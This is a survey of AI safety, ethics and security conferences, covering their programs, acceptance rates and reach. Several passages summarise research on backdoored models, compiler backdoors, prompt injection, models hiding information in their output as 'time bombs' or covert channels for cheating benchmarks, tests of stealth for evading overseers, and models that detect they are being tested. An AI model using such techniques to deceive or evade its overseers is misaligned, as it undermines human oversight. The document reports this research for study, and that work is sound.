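For its 2025 conference, SaTML encouraged authors to use language models or any other suitable tool, provided they described any use that was part of their method and took responsibility for the whole paper. FAccT prohibited generated text in 2026, but for 2027 it allows authors to use such text if they disclose it.

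### What SaTML publishes

Privacy, fairness and robustness were the main topics in the later part of the Copenhagen conference. In short posts during the event, IEEE SaTML (2025) described 23 research talks from the second afternoon and the third day. Eleven were about privacy, including two that also covered fairness, and four were about fairness alone. The remaining eight covered subjects such as malware detection, the laser sensors of self-driving cars, and differences between human and machine vision.

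Many of the privacy papers concerned differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a program's output would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. One speaker presented a way to audit whether a system provides the claimed guarantee, and another went through common mistakes in calculating that guarantee. Work like this needs reviewers who can follow the proofs and also distrust the software, and a machine learning or security conference can't count on having them.

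Security papers were more prominent in Toronto a year earlier, where two sessions covered attacks on models and defenses against them. A typical attack was the backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker adds to a model and activates later. An attacker might add a small Hello Kitty logo to some training pictures and give them a chosen wrong label, so that the trained model gives that label whenever the logo appears. Eleanor Clifford of Cambridge presented ImpNet, which puts the backdoor in the compiler, the program that turns a model's code into machine instructions. Checking the training data and the model's code would not reveal this backdoor.

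Large language models were more prominent in Munich. Six of the 21 papers on the first day were about attacking, protecting or identifying them. Yizhu Wang and colleagues, for example, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. They trained a separate model to remove these instructions before the text reaches the agent, and reported that attacks on several benchmarks then almost never succeeded. The filter works even when the developer has no access to the agent's internal parameters.

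In another Munich paper, François Frankart and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested software that looks for fraud on Ethereum, a blockchain, against realistic attacks. A real fraudster can't directly change the numbers this software uses to describe an account, as earlier researchers had assumed, and can only make transactions, which cost money and may change several of those numbers at once. The team's attack, which obeys these limits, fooled one type of model 78.4% of the time with two or three cheap transactions, while another type resisted 85.2% of attacks. A developer choosing between the two would learn little from a test with unrealistic attackers.

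SaTML also publishes studies of what people need from this technology. Kevin Kuo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon interviewed people involved in federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without sharing their data. They concluded that researchers had largely overlooked practical obstacles such as trust and incentives. Another team interviewed 20 Canadian security executives, who were most worried about employees leaking data through AI assistants, people steering the assistants into misuse, and scammers imitating a boss's voice. FAccT might also have accepted either paper.

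### How much of it is AI safety

Very little of SaTML's recent work is AI safety in the narrower sense, meaning research on catastrophic risks or on AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Only one of the 23 talks from Copenhagen and 21 first-day papers from Munich clearly fits. These aren't a random sample, since organizers group similar papers together and another day might have had a session on safety. But the known papers from the rest of the Munich program are on face recognition, encrypted training and Android malware, which suggests that the other sessions had much the same focus.

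The exception is a position paper by Ahmed Salem, Andrew Paverd and Sahar Abdelnabi of Microsoft. Developers usually assume that a language model retains nothing from a session unless they store the information themselves. Salem and colleagues showed that a model can hide information in its own output and recover it when someone later feeds that output back in. They used this to build "time bombs", backdoors that activate only after a series of interactions meets a secret condition. Tests that check each conversation separately could easily miss such a backdoor.

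Salem and colleagues also discussed how models might use such a channel to communicate covertly with each other, cheat on benchmarks or become more aware of their situation. A developer can already produce hidden memory with ordinary prompting or training. They were also concerned that a model might develop the ability without anyone intending it, though they considered this more speculative. FAccT's limits on scope would have made the paper a poor fit there.

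Under a wider definition of safety, much more of SaTML's program counts as safety research. Prompt injection can turn an AI agent against its user, and a backdoor could make a widely used model dangerous long after its release. The methods are relevant too, because a model with a hidden goal would resemble an attacker inside the system, and security researchers are used to asking how an attacker would respond to each new defense. But they generally assume that the attacker is a person, and few SaTML papers treat the model as the attacker. The conference's scope allows such papers, since its topics include "secure and safe machine learning in practice", but safety researchers seem to prefer to publish elsewhere.

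### Reach

SaTML publishes only a small part of the research in its field. Waseda University (2026) maintains a list of new preprints on adversarial machine learning, which continues an earlier list by Carlini. A program trained on the 13,697 papers in Carlini's list found 2,806 new ones between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026. Even if all 123 numbered submissions in Munich had been accepted papers on adversarial machine learning, they would equal only about 4% of that total. Many preprints never appear at any conference, so SaTML's share of published work is probably higher, but still small.

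The older security conferences also publish many papers on the subject. Okhravi and Pöpper (2025), in *NDSS’25 Statistics*, reported that NDSS accepted 211 of 1,311 submissions in 2025, or 16.1%, not counting 58 desk rejections. The security of machine learning was the most common topic among both the accepted and the rejected papers. If only a fifth of the accepted papers were on this topic, NDSS published about 42 of them, more than SaTML's whole program in 2024. In 2026, NDSS accepted 265 papers across all topics.

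Specialists also publish heavily at the flagship conferences. CISPA, a large German research center for information security, had 20 papers at ICLR 2026 and 16 at ICML that year. Not all of these were about security or privacy, but one of the ICLR papers, on how well differential privacy protects sensitive data used to adapt a language model, would have suited SaTML well. It went instead to ICLR, which has a far larger audience and counts for more with most hiring committees.

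The earlier workshops still run too. AISec, a workshop on AI and security, held its 18th meeting in October 2025 at CCS, another major security conference. SaTML added a meeting without ending the old division, so its founders are still some way from a unified community.

SaTML does attract researchers known at the flagships. The first day in Munich included work by David Wagner of Berkeley, Danqi Chen of Princeton and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon, along with researchers from Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic. SaTML also has links with the fairness community. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had helped repeat the "Gender Shades" test, gave a keynote in Toronto on auditing AI systems. Moritz Hardt, co-founder of FAT/ML, gave one in Munich, according to IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. These people can carry ideas between conferences. Nobody seems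 to have counted how many SaTML authors also publish at a flagship, or how often flagship papers cite SaTML.

The public rankings give authors little reason to choose SaTML. It doesn't appear to be on CSRankings' list of conferences or to have a grade from CORE. Its h5-index is bound to be low for now, because the five years it covers, 2021 to 2025, include only three SaTML conferences, with perhaps 125 to 145 papers in total.

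NDSS's recent experience suggests how much rankings matter. Its submissions rose from 694 in 2024 to 1,311 in 2025, after Chinese rankings promoted it to the top tier. In NDSS Symposium's *NDSS’25 Insights* (2025), program co-chair Christina Pöpper said the promotion seemed to have brought in many more papers from China, though she could only speculate about the causes. Growing interest in AI must also have contributed. A similar promotion could bring SaTML many more strong papers, but also more weak ones to review. At NDSS, 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews in 2025, nearly 22 each.

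## IASEAI: a conference run by a safety and ethics association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) runs a newer conference than FAccT or SaTML. Its proceedings published a proposal in July 2026 for a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Such a proposal would be hard to publish at FAccT, which excludes purely hypothetical concerns, or at SaTML, which mostly publishes technical work. The same volume has papers on fairness in recommendation software and on AI companies' environmental records.

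IASEAI began as a membership association that wanted governments to regulate AI, and it founded its conference directly. FAccT and SaTML were started by researchers who already met at workshops and wanted a better place to publish.

### The association

IASEAI is a nonprofit founded in 2024 and based in Paris. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, leads it as president pro tempore. Mark Nitzberg, also of Berkeley, is its interim executive director. IASEAI has 136 affiliated organizations from over 100 countries, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a members' webinar.

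Russell already had a workshop he could have expanded. CHAI, the research center he founded at Berkeley, invited about 250 people to the California coast in June 2026, according to *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This helps people try out unfinished ideas, but it doesn't suit an association that wants to pressure governments publicly.

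IASEAI's policy goals for 2026 include a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, privacy for conversations with AI, and rules to stop AI systems from making children emotionally dependent on them. It also wants limits on autonomous weapons. One idea is a binding principle for members, modeled on the American Medical Association's rule against doctors taking part in executions. A conference could not do this because it has no members to bind. IASEAI is also seeking a formal liaison role at ISO, which writes international technical standards, and accreditation at the UN.

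The association relies on volunteers and accepts no corporate gifts, according to Stellar Moments. It therefore avoids the dispute over corporate sponsorship that has divided FAccT, but it also gives up a source of money that covered about a third of FAccT's budget in 2022. IASEAI doesn't seem to have published a list of its donors, so outsiders can't tell who funds the conference or whether most of the money comes from a few people or foundations.

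### Why it combines safety and ethics

Researchers on AI safety and AI ethics had quarreled in public not long before. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, partly because people might lose control of them. Russell signed it. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds and left out the harm that companies were already doing. Some safety researchers thought that ethics researchers neglected the worst possible outcomes.

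Roytburg and Miller found in *Mind the Gap!* that the two groups also seldom wrote papers together. Their paper, which calls for the fields to unite, appeared in IASEAI's proceedings.

IASEAI's policy program may give ethics and safety researchers a practical reason to ally. Russell wants "red lines", a list of things an AI system must never do, and he wants companies to prove before release that their systems comply. The list could include impersonating people, which worries ethics researchers, and copying itself to other computers or advising on biological weapons, which worry safety researchers. The same legal mechanism would cover them all, with only the permitted level of risk differing. Russell suggested that society might tolerate one impersonation a month, but a risk of human extinction no higher than about one in 100 million per year.

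Russell also argued that technology companies have about $20 trillion of capital behind them, while public opinion is closer to IASEAI's position. The safety and ethics research communities are both small and both want binding rules, so they have reason to lobby together.

The alliance could still split over what the rules should require. Russell acknowledged that nobody understands current language models well enough to calculate such a small risk, and he suspects that developers may have to build AI in some other way. A researcher whose main concern is discrimination in lending may be satisfied with audits of existing systems and not want to replace them. Even if the two fields agree on regulation, a program committee still has to decide how to divide its talks between them.

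### The first conference, February 2025

IASEAI held its first conference on February 6 and 7, 2025, at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy. The AI Action Summit, a meeting of political leaders and company executives, began in the same city on February 10. The OECD listed the conference as one of its key events before the summit in its *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025), and its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, spoke at the conference.

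The conference was connected to the summit mainly through its timing and guests. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*, the official program for the week, lists another scientific conference on the same two days, at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Staff of OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, attended both, and its *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* treats them as parts of the summit's "Science Days".

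Attendance was free but required an invitation. Applicants sent a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. An abstract gives organizers far less to judge than a full paper, so a talk in 2025 carried little academic credit. IASEAI doesn't seem to have published an attendance figure.

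The program had more than 40 talks, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argued by video that language models understand words much as people do. He also said that copies of a model can share what they learn almost instantly, while people pass on knowledge slowly, and he called the implication "very scary". On a panel about planning for future risks, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said that nobody yet knows the right limits for AI, but that governments should already be building the capacity to set and enforce them. Mitchell also took part, less than two years after her dispute with the signatories of the pause letter.

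Evi Micha's talk was more mathematical. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Many developers assume the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which every answer has a score *r* and a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If A scores one point more than B, people should choose it 73% of the time. Micha treated the task as a kind of election, because it turns many people's preferences into a single ranking. She showed that the usual model violates basic principles that economists expect of a voting rule, and she proposed rules that do better. Her paper had appeared at NeurIPS two months earlier, so in this case IASEAI gave research from a flagship conference a new audience instead of competing for it.

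At the end of the conference, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action, which included more publicly funded research and measures to prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society. FAccT and SaTML publish papers without taking a shared political position. The call to action makes IASEAI more useful to campaigners, but it may put off researchers who care about the problems and disagree with the remedies.

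### The second conference, February 2026

The next conference ran from February 24 to 26, 2026, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. According to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*, it drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. That is nearly twice the attendance of the first FAT* conference and about five times that of SaTML in 2024.

Forbes used the word "researchers" loosely. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes one panel that included an index of AI and human rights, a talk on trends in AI governance, and a speaker from WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to document abuses.

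Other sessions were closer to computer science. Felix Jahn and colleagues presented GRACE, a design for keeping an autonomous AI agent within moral limits, according to *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* by DFKI, a German AI research center. One part of GRACE determines which actions are permitted, using logical rules it learns from a human instructor's feedback. A second part, which contains the agent, picks the most effective permitted action, and a third monitors compliance. Jahn and colleagues illustrated the design with an AI therapy assistant. Keeping the moral rules separate should make them easier to inspect than rules encoded in a model's parameters, though the system depends heavily on the instructor's judgment.

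Two members of the GRACE team also organized an IASEAI workshop on human oversight of AI under EU law, with a psychologist and a legal scholar. IASEAI has begun to host its own workshops, as SaTML will in 2027.

As of early December 2026, IASEAI does not seem to have announced a 2027 conference. The calls for papers for FAccT 2027 and SaTML 2027 have already closed.

### The proceedings

The second conference has formal proceedings, which the first seems to have lacked. AAAI Press, the publisher run by the main American AI society, released them on July 15, 2026, almost five months after the meeting. The AAAI website lists 58 items. AAAI also publishes the proceedings of AIES, an older conference that held its ninth edition in Malmö in October, according to AAAI (2026).

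IASEAI limited papers to ten pages, not counting references, and warned authors that it would not review longer ones. Authors signed a copyright agreement for each accepted paper, and AAAI Press registered a DOI, a permanent identifier, for it. The papers are therefore archival. AAAI Press allows a more open license if an author's employer or funder requires one.

The publisher leaves out appendices and suggests that authors post a longer version online. This is a nuisance for machine learning researchers, who often put proofs and experimental details in appendices. A reader who wants to check those details has to find the longer version.

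IASEAI doesn't appear to have published the number of submissions or an acceptance rate, so a hiring committee can't tell whether the 58 items came from 100 submissions or 400. The conference had roughly 14 participants per paper, compared with about five at SaTML in 2024. Some people may have presented posters or talks that aren't in the proceedings, but most of the audience probably came to listen, meet people or discuss policy.

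### What the papers are about

The proceedings list papers alphabetically by first author. The 25 papers from Li to Scher are a reasonable sample, because surnames have little to do with subject matter. Judging by their titles, they divide as follows.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Technical machine learning, including tests of models | 11 |
| Law, policy and governance | 9 |
| Critiques of how people evaluate AI | 2 |
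| What people want or need from AI and robots | 2 |
| The AI safety and ethics research communities | 1 |

If the same share holds for the whole volume, about 26 of the 58 items are technical. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 34.

The 11 technical papers also vary in topic. Four are about the safety of a system's behavior. For example, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models for stealth and situational awareness, abilities that could help a model evade its overseers, and Donggeon David Oh and colleagues studied reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) with a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Four more are about bias, fairness or privacy. The last three are about particular uses of AI: self-driving cars, foot complications in diabetic patients, and chatbots' answers to users with symptoms of psychosis.

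The governance papers are similarly varied. Thiago Guimarães Moraes wrote about legal protection under the EU's AI Act, and Aris Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 data centers outside the US to assess how independent other countries' computing power is. Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed the agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

Many of these papers could have gone elsewhere. FAccT might have taken the work on fairness, SaTML the work on privacy, and ICML the paper on reinforcement learning. IASEAI matters more to authors such as Scher, whose subject is too speculative for FAccT and too political for a machine learning conference. For the others, its main attraction is probably the audience. A machine learning researcher who presents a test for stealth at IASEAI may have a lawyer in the audience, which is unlikely at a NeurIPS poster.

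### Reach among policymakers

IASEAI has had unusually good access to international organizations for such a young body. The OECD hosted its first conference, and its second was held at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. On February 18, 2026, six days before the second conference, IASEAI co-hosted an invitation-only event in New Delhi for about 250 policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, according to AI Safety Connect, the other host. One workshop there covered how to define and govern unacceptable risks from AI.

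There is less evidence that IASEAI has changed anyone's mind. A representative of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the first conference mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety. Days after the conference, the US and the UK declined to sign the AI Action Summit's declaration, and Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "strangle" the technology. The group concluded that safety advocates needed to debate people who doubt the case for regulation on economic or national security grounds.

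The same gap may have remained in 2026. The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, an unsigned news summary, reports that the US sent no meaningful delegation to the second conference. This is weak evidence, but it would fit the US government's position at the summit a year earlier. If the report is right, the country with the most powerful AI companies was largely absent from the policy discussions.

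Any influence would also be hard to prove, even if IASEAI's proposals appeared in new laws, because other people had made several of them first. For example, in 2024, before IASEAI had held any conference, the EU adopted a rule that people must generally be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

### Reach among machine learning researchers

The speakers included some of the best-known people in machine learning. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, took part in both conferences. Zico Kolter, the head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, was on a panel with Hadfield in 2025. But most of these people were already concerned about AI risk, and their fame doesn't show that their colleagues paid attention.

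The authors are better evidence, since several of the 25 papers come from people who publish regularly at the flagship conferences, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Li's paper is about which tasks people would like robots to take over and how that relates to their time and well-being, a subject that might have made it hard to publish at NeurIPS. Nobody seems to have counted how many IASEAI authors also publish at flagship conferences.

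It is too early to judge IASEAI by citations. The proceedings have been out for less than five months, and a paper at a flagship venue that cites them would need months of review before it appeared. Early citations of *Mind the Gap!* may not be due to IASEAI, because the paper was already online in 2025. Google Scholar's h5-index excludes venues with fewer than 100 articles in five years, so IASEAI, at its present size, would need a second volume to qualify.

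One volume is also not enough to tell whether good authors will return. Some may have submitted in 2026 out of curiosity or loyalty to the organizers, and they could go back to older conferences if these papers bring them no credit.

### Conferences run by alignment researchers

Alignment researchers also run open conferences outside the flagships. These are smaller and more technical than IASEAI's, and they have no comparable policy program.

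The Technical AI Safety Conference held its third edition, a free one-day event, in Oxford in 2026, according to AI Safety Tracker, a calendar of meetings in the field. The conference doesn't seem to review full papers or publish proceedings. A talk there probably earns about as much credit as a workshop paper.

ILIAD, a conference on mainly mathematical approaches to alignment, first met in Berkeley in 2024. Participants propose much of the program themselves, but the organizers have also started a small series of reviewed proceedings. Publishing there gives authors a citable paper and expert comments on their work, though it probably counts for little with a university committee that has never heard of ILIAD.

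For a student in a machine learning department, the informal option may be better, because a strong result presented in Oxford can still be submitted to NeurIPS. Publishing it with IASEAI would rule that out, and IASEAI's selectivity is unknown. For a policy researcher, a reviewed ten-page paper from an established publisher is worth having even before IASEAI has a reputation. NeurIPS would probably reject an analysis of frontier AI companies' safety policies, and a talk without a paper would be hard to list as a publication.

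## AIES and the AAAI alignment track: sharing a larger conference

AAAI, the main American AI society, has given ethics and safety researchers two options between running a workshop and starting a conference entirely on their own. In 2018 it helped found AIES, the conference on AI, ethics and society, which met alongside AAAI's main conference for three years before moving to its own dates. Since 2025 the main conference has also had a special track on AI alignment.

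AAAI's conference has grown to a size similar to that of the three flagships, though it isn't one of them. AAAI (2026) reported nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 conference. Most were in computer vision, machine learning and language processing, so a community that shares AAAI's site or program is close to many mainstream machine learning researchers.

### The first AIES

AAAI and the ACM announced AIES in September 2017. In the announcement, published by the ACM's interest group on AI (SIGAI), the two societies listed several worries about the spread of AI: value alignment (making AI systems act on human values), biased data, regulation and lost jobs. They thought only people from many disciplines working together could deal with these. The first conference met in New Orleans on February 2 and 3, 2018, just before the main AAAI conference, and AAAI handled the logistics.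 AIES sold out, with over 300 people registered.

The program chairs were the economist Jason Furman for AI and jobs, Gary Marchant for law, Huw Price for philosophy, and Francesca Rossi of IBM for AI itself, according to AIES (2018). The sponsors included IBM and DeepMind, as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, two nonprofits concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The evening before the conference, AIES held a public discussion at Tulane University on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", as it announced in *Panels*.

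Sharing a site made it easy for AAAI's usual audience to attend AIES sessions. David Abel, then a machine learning researcher at Brown University, began that Friday at a tutorial on bandits, a class of trial-and-error learning problems, and then went to an AIES session on governance. His *AAAI 2018 Notes* (Abel, 2018) lists talks on a global approach to regulating AI, an international regulatory body and how to regulate for accidents. He would have been much less likely to fly to another city for them. Nobody seems to have counted how many others did the same.

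### AIES and FAccT

AIES met three weeks before the first FAT* conference, and the organizers of the two had announced their plans within about a month of each other. Both groups were responding to the spread of automated decisions and wanted lawyers and social scientists to take part. The announcements don't suggest that they coordinated. AIES's date depended on AAAI's, which meets every winter, while the FAT* organizers were free to choose their own.

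FAT* grew out of workshops whose organizers already knew each other, while two professional societies created AIES and recruited prominent people to lead it. This may help explain why AIES began with a wider range of subjects and a less distinct community.

AIES and FAccT overlap in scope. Unlike FAccT, AIES is limited to AI, but it has had more room for speculation about where AI is heading and for questions such as how automation affects employment or whether a machine can make moral decisions. AAAI (2025) describes AIES as a place for work on "morality, law, policy, psychology, the other social sciences, and AI", with program chairs from several of these fields.

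Fairness is also less dominant at AIES. By Stanford HAI's keyword count, 32% of AIES papers in 2024 were about fairness and bias, compared with about 47% at FAccT. Many papers could still go to either conference. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped organize FAT/ML in 2015, co-wrote a 2025 AIES paper on who should control genetic data.

### Moving away from AAAI

AIES met beside AAAI again in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 both conferences were online, and AIES took place in May, about three months after AAAI. AIES next met in person at Keble College, Oxford, from August 1 to 3, 2022, according to its program guide, *Fifth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2022).

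The organizers don't seem to have explained the move publicly. The pandemic may have made it easier, because online conferences don't need to share a venue or spare attendees a second trip. A summer date also suits law professors and philosophers, who usually teach in February and had little reason to stay for the rest of AAAI.

The figures below come from the AIES program guide, *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025), and the acceptance rates are calculated from them.

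| Year | Timing | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Beside AAAI | 162 | 61 | 38% | 44 |
| 2019 | Beside AAAI | 220 | 70 | 32% | 88 |
| 2020 | Beside AAAI | 211 | 71 | 34% | 80 |
| 2021 | Own dates | 278 | 106 | 38% | 93 |
| 2022 | Own dates | 235 | 79 | 34% | 163 |
| 2023 | Own dates | 237 | 68 | 29% | 139 |
| 2024 | Own dates | 468 | 150 | 32% | 219 |
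| 2025 | Own dates | 748 | 238 | 32% | 690 |

The guide's introduction gives 57 papers for 2018 instead of 61. The 748 submissions for 2025 exclude "a handful" that the chairs desk-rejected before review. The conference chairs called the 2025 selection the most competitive so far, which is true in absolute numbers, but the acceptance rate was lower in 2023 and the same in 2019.

AIES held its 2026 conference from October 12 to 14. Its call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), set a deadline of May 21, with decisions due by July 16, eight weeks later. The call leaves the ACM out of the conference's name. AIES doesn't appear to have published its 2026 submission or acceptance numbers yet, so it isn't clear whether the rapid growth continued.

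### Did separation cause the growth?

The timing suggests that separating from AAAI didn't cause AIES's growth. Submissions rose by about a third in 2021, the first year apart, but nobody had to travel that year. They then fell back, and in 2023 AIES received only 12% more papers than in its last year alongside AAAI. The large increases came in 2024 and 2025, three and four years after the split.

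Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AAAI's main conference also grew quickly. Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,957 submissions for 2025, and about 23,000 papers went to review for 2026. AIES might therefore have grown a great deal if it had stayed.

AIES may also have gained submissions from its new schedule. FAccT makes its decisions in spring, so authors have time to revise rejected papers before AIES's deadline in late May. FAccT rejected about 660 papers in 2026. If one in five was resubmitted to AIES, that would be about 130 papers. Neither conference has published figures on resubmissions, so the true share could be much smaller or larger.

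Separating from AAAI probably helped AIES absorb its growth. The first conference had two days before AAAI began. In Madrid in 2025, the organizers had three days and scheduled the talks one session at a time in a single auditorium, with the remaining papers as posters. They told authors that a talk was no more prestigious than a poster, because they had chosen the talks to make coherent sessions. Fitting 238 papers into AAAI's site and schedule in this format would have been difficult.

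A shortage of reviewers doesn't seem to have limited AIES's growth either. Its committee more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, to 690 people, or roughly one member per paper. But many of them must have been new to the conference.

### Authors and subjects before and after

No one appears to have counted AIES's authors by discipline or checked how many also publish at flagship conferences, though some certainly do. Michael Kearns and James Zou, both well known in machine learning, co-wrote a paper in the 2025 program on making language models fairer when they make predictions from tables of data. The conference has also kept its mixture of disciplines since the move. On the same day, Mohamed Abdalla presented a guide to resistance for technology workers, and another team reported experiments on whether people managed by AI accept lower pay.

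The subjects have changed more. The first AIES gave considerable attention to advanced AI and how to control it. In 2025, the session titles included "Shifting Power in AI Ecosystems", "Mitigating Bias" and "Integrating AI into the Workplace", and none referred to superintelligence. There was a discussion titled "Alignment with Whom?", but it was about whose judgment AI should follow. Most of this program would also have suited FAccT.

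This shift may have had causes other than the move away from AAAI. By 2025, language models had given ethicists many real systems to study, and researchers working on long-term risks had more venues for their work, including AAAI.

AIES's organizers now describe it as a "selective, full-fledged, independent conference". It is separate from AAAI's main conference, but AAAI is still its parent society. In Madrid the conference chairs thanked AAAI's staff for doing "much of the heavy lifting", and AAAI Press publishes the proceedings, as it does for IASEAI. This support spares AIES's organizers much of the work that a wholly new conference requires. But AIES no longer shares a site with the main conference, so people like Abel can't walk in from the next room.

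### How AAAI's alignment track began

The alignment track began as "Safe and Robust AI", a track AAAI created for its 2023 conference with chairs from MIT, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon. Judging by AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, the chairs were mainly interested in engineering. For example, they asked for algorithms that could guarantee their own safety or detect when conditions had changed too much to trust a prediction.

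In 2024 the track became "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI", and in 2025 "AI Alignment". The AAAI call for 2025 still used the old track's initials in its rule on submission limits, so the organizers evidently adapted an existing track, but they brought in different people to run it. The five chairs were Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman of MIT, Cem Anil and Joe Benton of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio. Hadfield-Menell has remained a chair for 2026 and 2027, while the others have changed.

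The new call covered eight topics. Some were technical, such as learning what people value, supervising very capable systems, and interpretability. Others were governance, superintelligence, and ways for the people affected by AI to help choose its values. The range is much wider than in 2023, and a paper on regulation could now count as an AAAI technical paper.

For 2027, AAAI (2026) expanded the list to ten topics. It replaced "superintelligence" with AI systems that improve themselves or carry out AI research. The organizers also ask what happens to a safety test when a model detects that it is being tested, and how to measure manipulation and emotional dependence. These changes closely follow recent developments in AI, which is easier for a track with an annual call than for a conference whose scope is set in a strategic plan.

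### How the track reviews papers

Authors choose between the main track and the alignment track when they submit, and AAAI won't move a paper between them. Main-track reviewers score a paper's significance, novelty, soundness, clarity and relevance to the AAAI community. Alignment-track reviewers consider whether the paper addresses a central problem in making AI safe and aligned, engages with earlier alignment research, offers a new method or perspective, and has a good enough evaluation. For 2027 they will also consider whether it contributes a dataset, measurement or tool that others can use.

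These criteria matter most for papers without a new algorithm, such as Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's 2026 paper on how to design reporting systems for harms from general-purpose AI. Main-track reviewers could accept such a paper, since AAAI allows critical and integrative work, but they might not know the literature or see the paper's relevance to AI research.

The rest of the process largely follows AAAI's rules. Papers have seven pages of content plus references. In 2026 each author could submit at most ten papers across the main track and the two special tracks, on alignment and AI for social impact. The alignment track has some freedom over timing. Its deadline for the 2027 conference was August 21, more than three weeks after the main track's, though both will announce decisions on November 30. Its timetable also has no date for early rejections, which the main track sends out after a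 first round of reviews.

### Submissions and acceptances

The track's proceedings contain 66 papers for 2025 and 106 for 2026, an increase of 61%. AAAI doesn't seem to have published the number of submissions to the track for either year.

The submission numbers of accepted papers allow a rough estimate of the track's acceptance rate for 2026. The highest number on the list of talks is 752. If AAAI numbered submissions to the track from 1, it received at least 752 and accepted at most 14%. But some numbers may belong to abstracts that were registered without a paper being submitted later, in which case the rate would be higher.

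DFKI's *Two IML Contributions to AAAI 2026* (2026) reports that the main conference accepted 4,167 of 23,680 submissions, or 17.6%. As a share of the nearly 29,000 papers AAAI originally received, that is about 14%. The alignment track was therefore probably not an easy way into AAAI, though this evidence isn't conclusive.

### What the track publishes

The 2026 track had ten sessions of talks, with five papers in each, according to the schedule from AAAI (2025).

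| Subject of the sessions | Sessions | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, defenses and robustness | 3 | 15 |
| Learning from people's preferences | 2 | 10 |
| Benchmarks and tests of behavior | 2 | 10 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 5 |
| Foundations and methods | 1 | 5 |
| Safety, oversight and governance of advanced AI | 1 | 5 |

Much of this is close to SaTML's program. For example, Ian McKenzie and colleagues presented attacks on the layers of safeguards that developers put around a language model. Other papers in the proceedings address problems that SaTML rarely covers. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias as an obstacle to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. Matthew Lyle Olson and colleagues built a multi-agent test of how well language models deceive.

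The 2025 volume has an even clearer example of work that needed such a venue, a paper that would have been a poor fit for FAccT or SaTML. In it, Andrew Garber, Stuart Russell and colleagues used game theory to study when an AI system would let a person switch it off if the two had different information.

Other papers have little obvious connection to alignment. The 2026 proceedings include a test of Chinese essay writing, a system for explaining melanoma diagnoses, and a measure of how realistic three-dimensional shapes look. The last has "alignment" in its title, but in a different sense. Relevance is the track's first criterion, so reviewers must have interpreted it generously. Work on explanations does fall within the call for papers, and accepting a wide range of papers may bring new people into the field. But that range also makes it harder for a hiring committee to know what to infer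 about an author from a paper in the track.

### What authors get and what they don't control

Papers accepted to the alignment track appear in AAAI's own proceedings, where the 2025 papers fill issue 26 of 28. An author can list such a paper on a CV as an AAAI paper. It should also help the author's department in CSRankings, which counts AAAI but not AIES. A new alignment conference couldn't offer these benefits for years, if ever.

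The alignment track also gave talks to almost half of its papers in 2026 (50 talks), while NeurIPS gave talks to fewer than 2% of its main-track papers in 2025. All ten sessions took place in the same room in Singapore over four days, so someone who stayed there would have attended something much like a small alignment conference.

That arrangement also limits the track's reach. AAAI ran many sessions at once, so although a computer vision researcher didn't have to pay for a separate trip to hear about oversight, they had to leave the vision talks to do so. AAAI doesn't seem to have published attendance for individual sessions.

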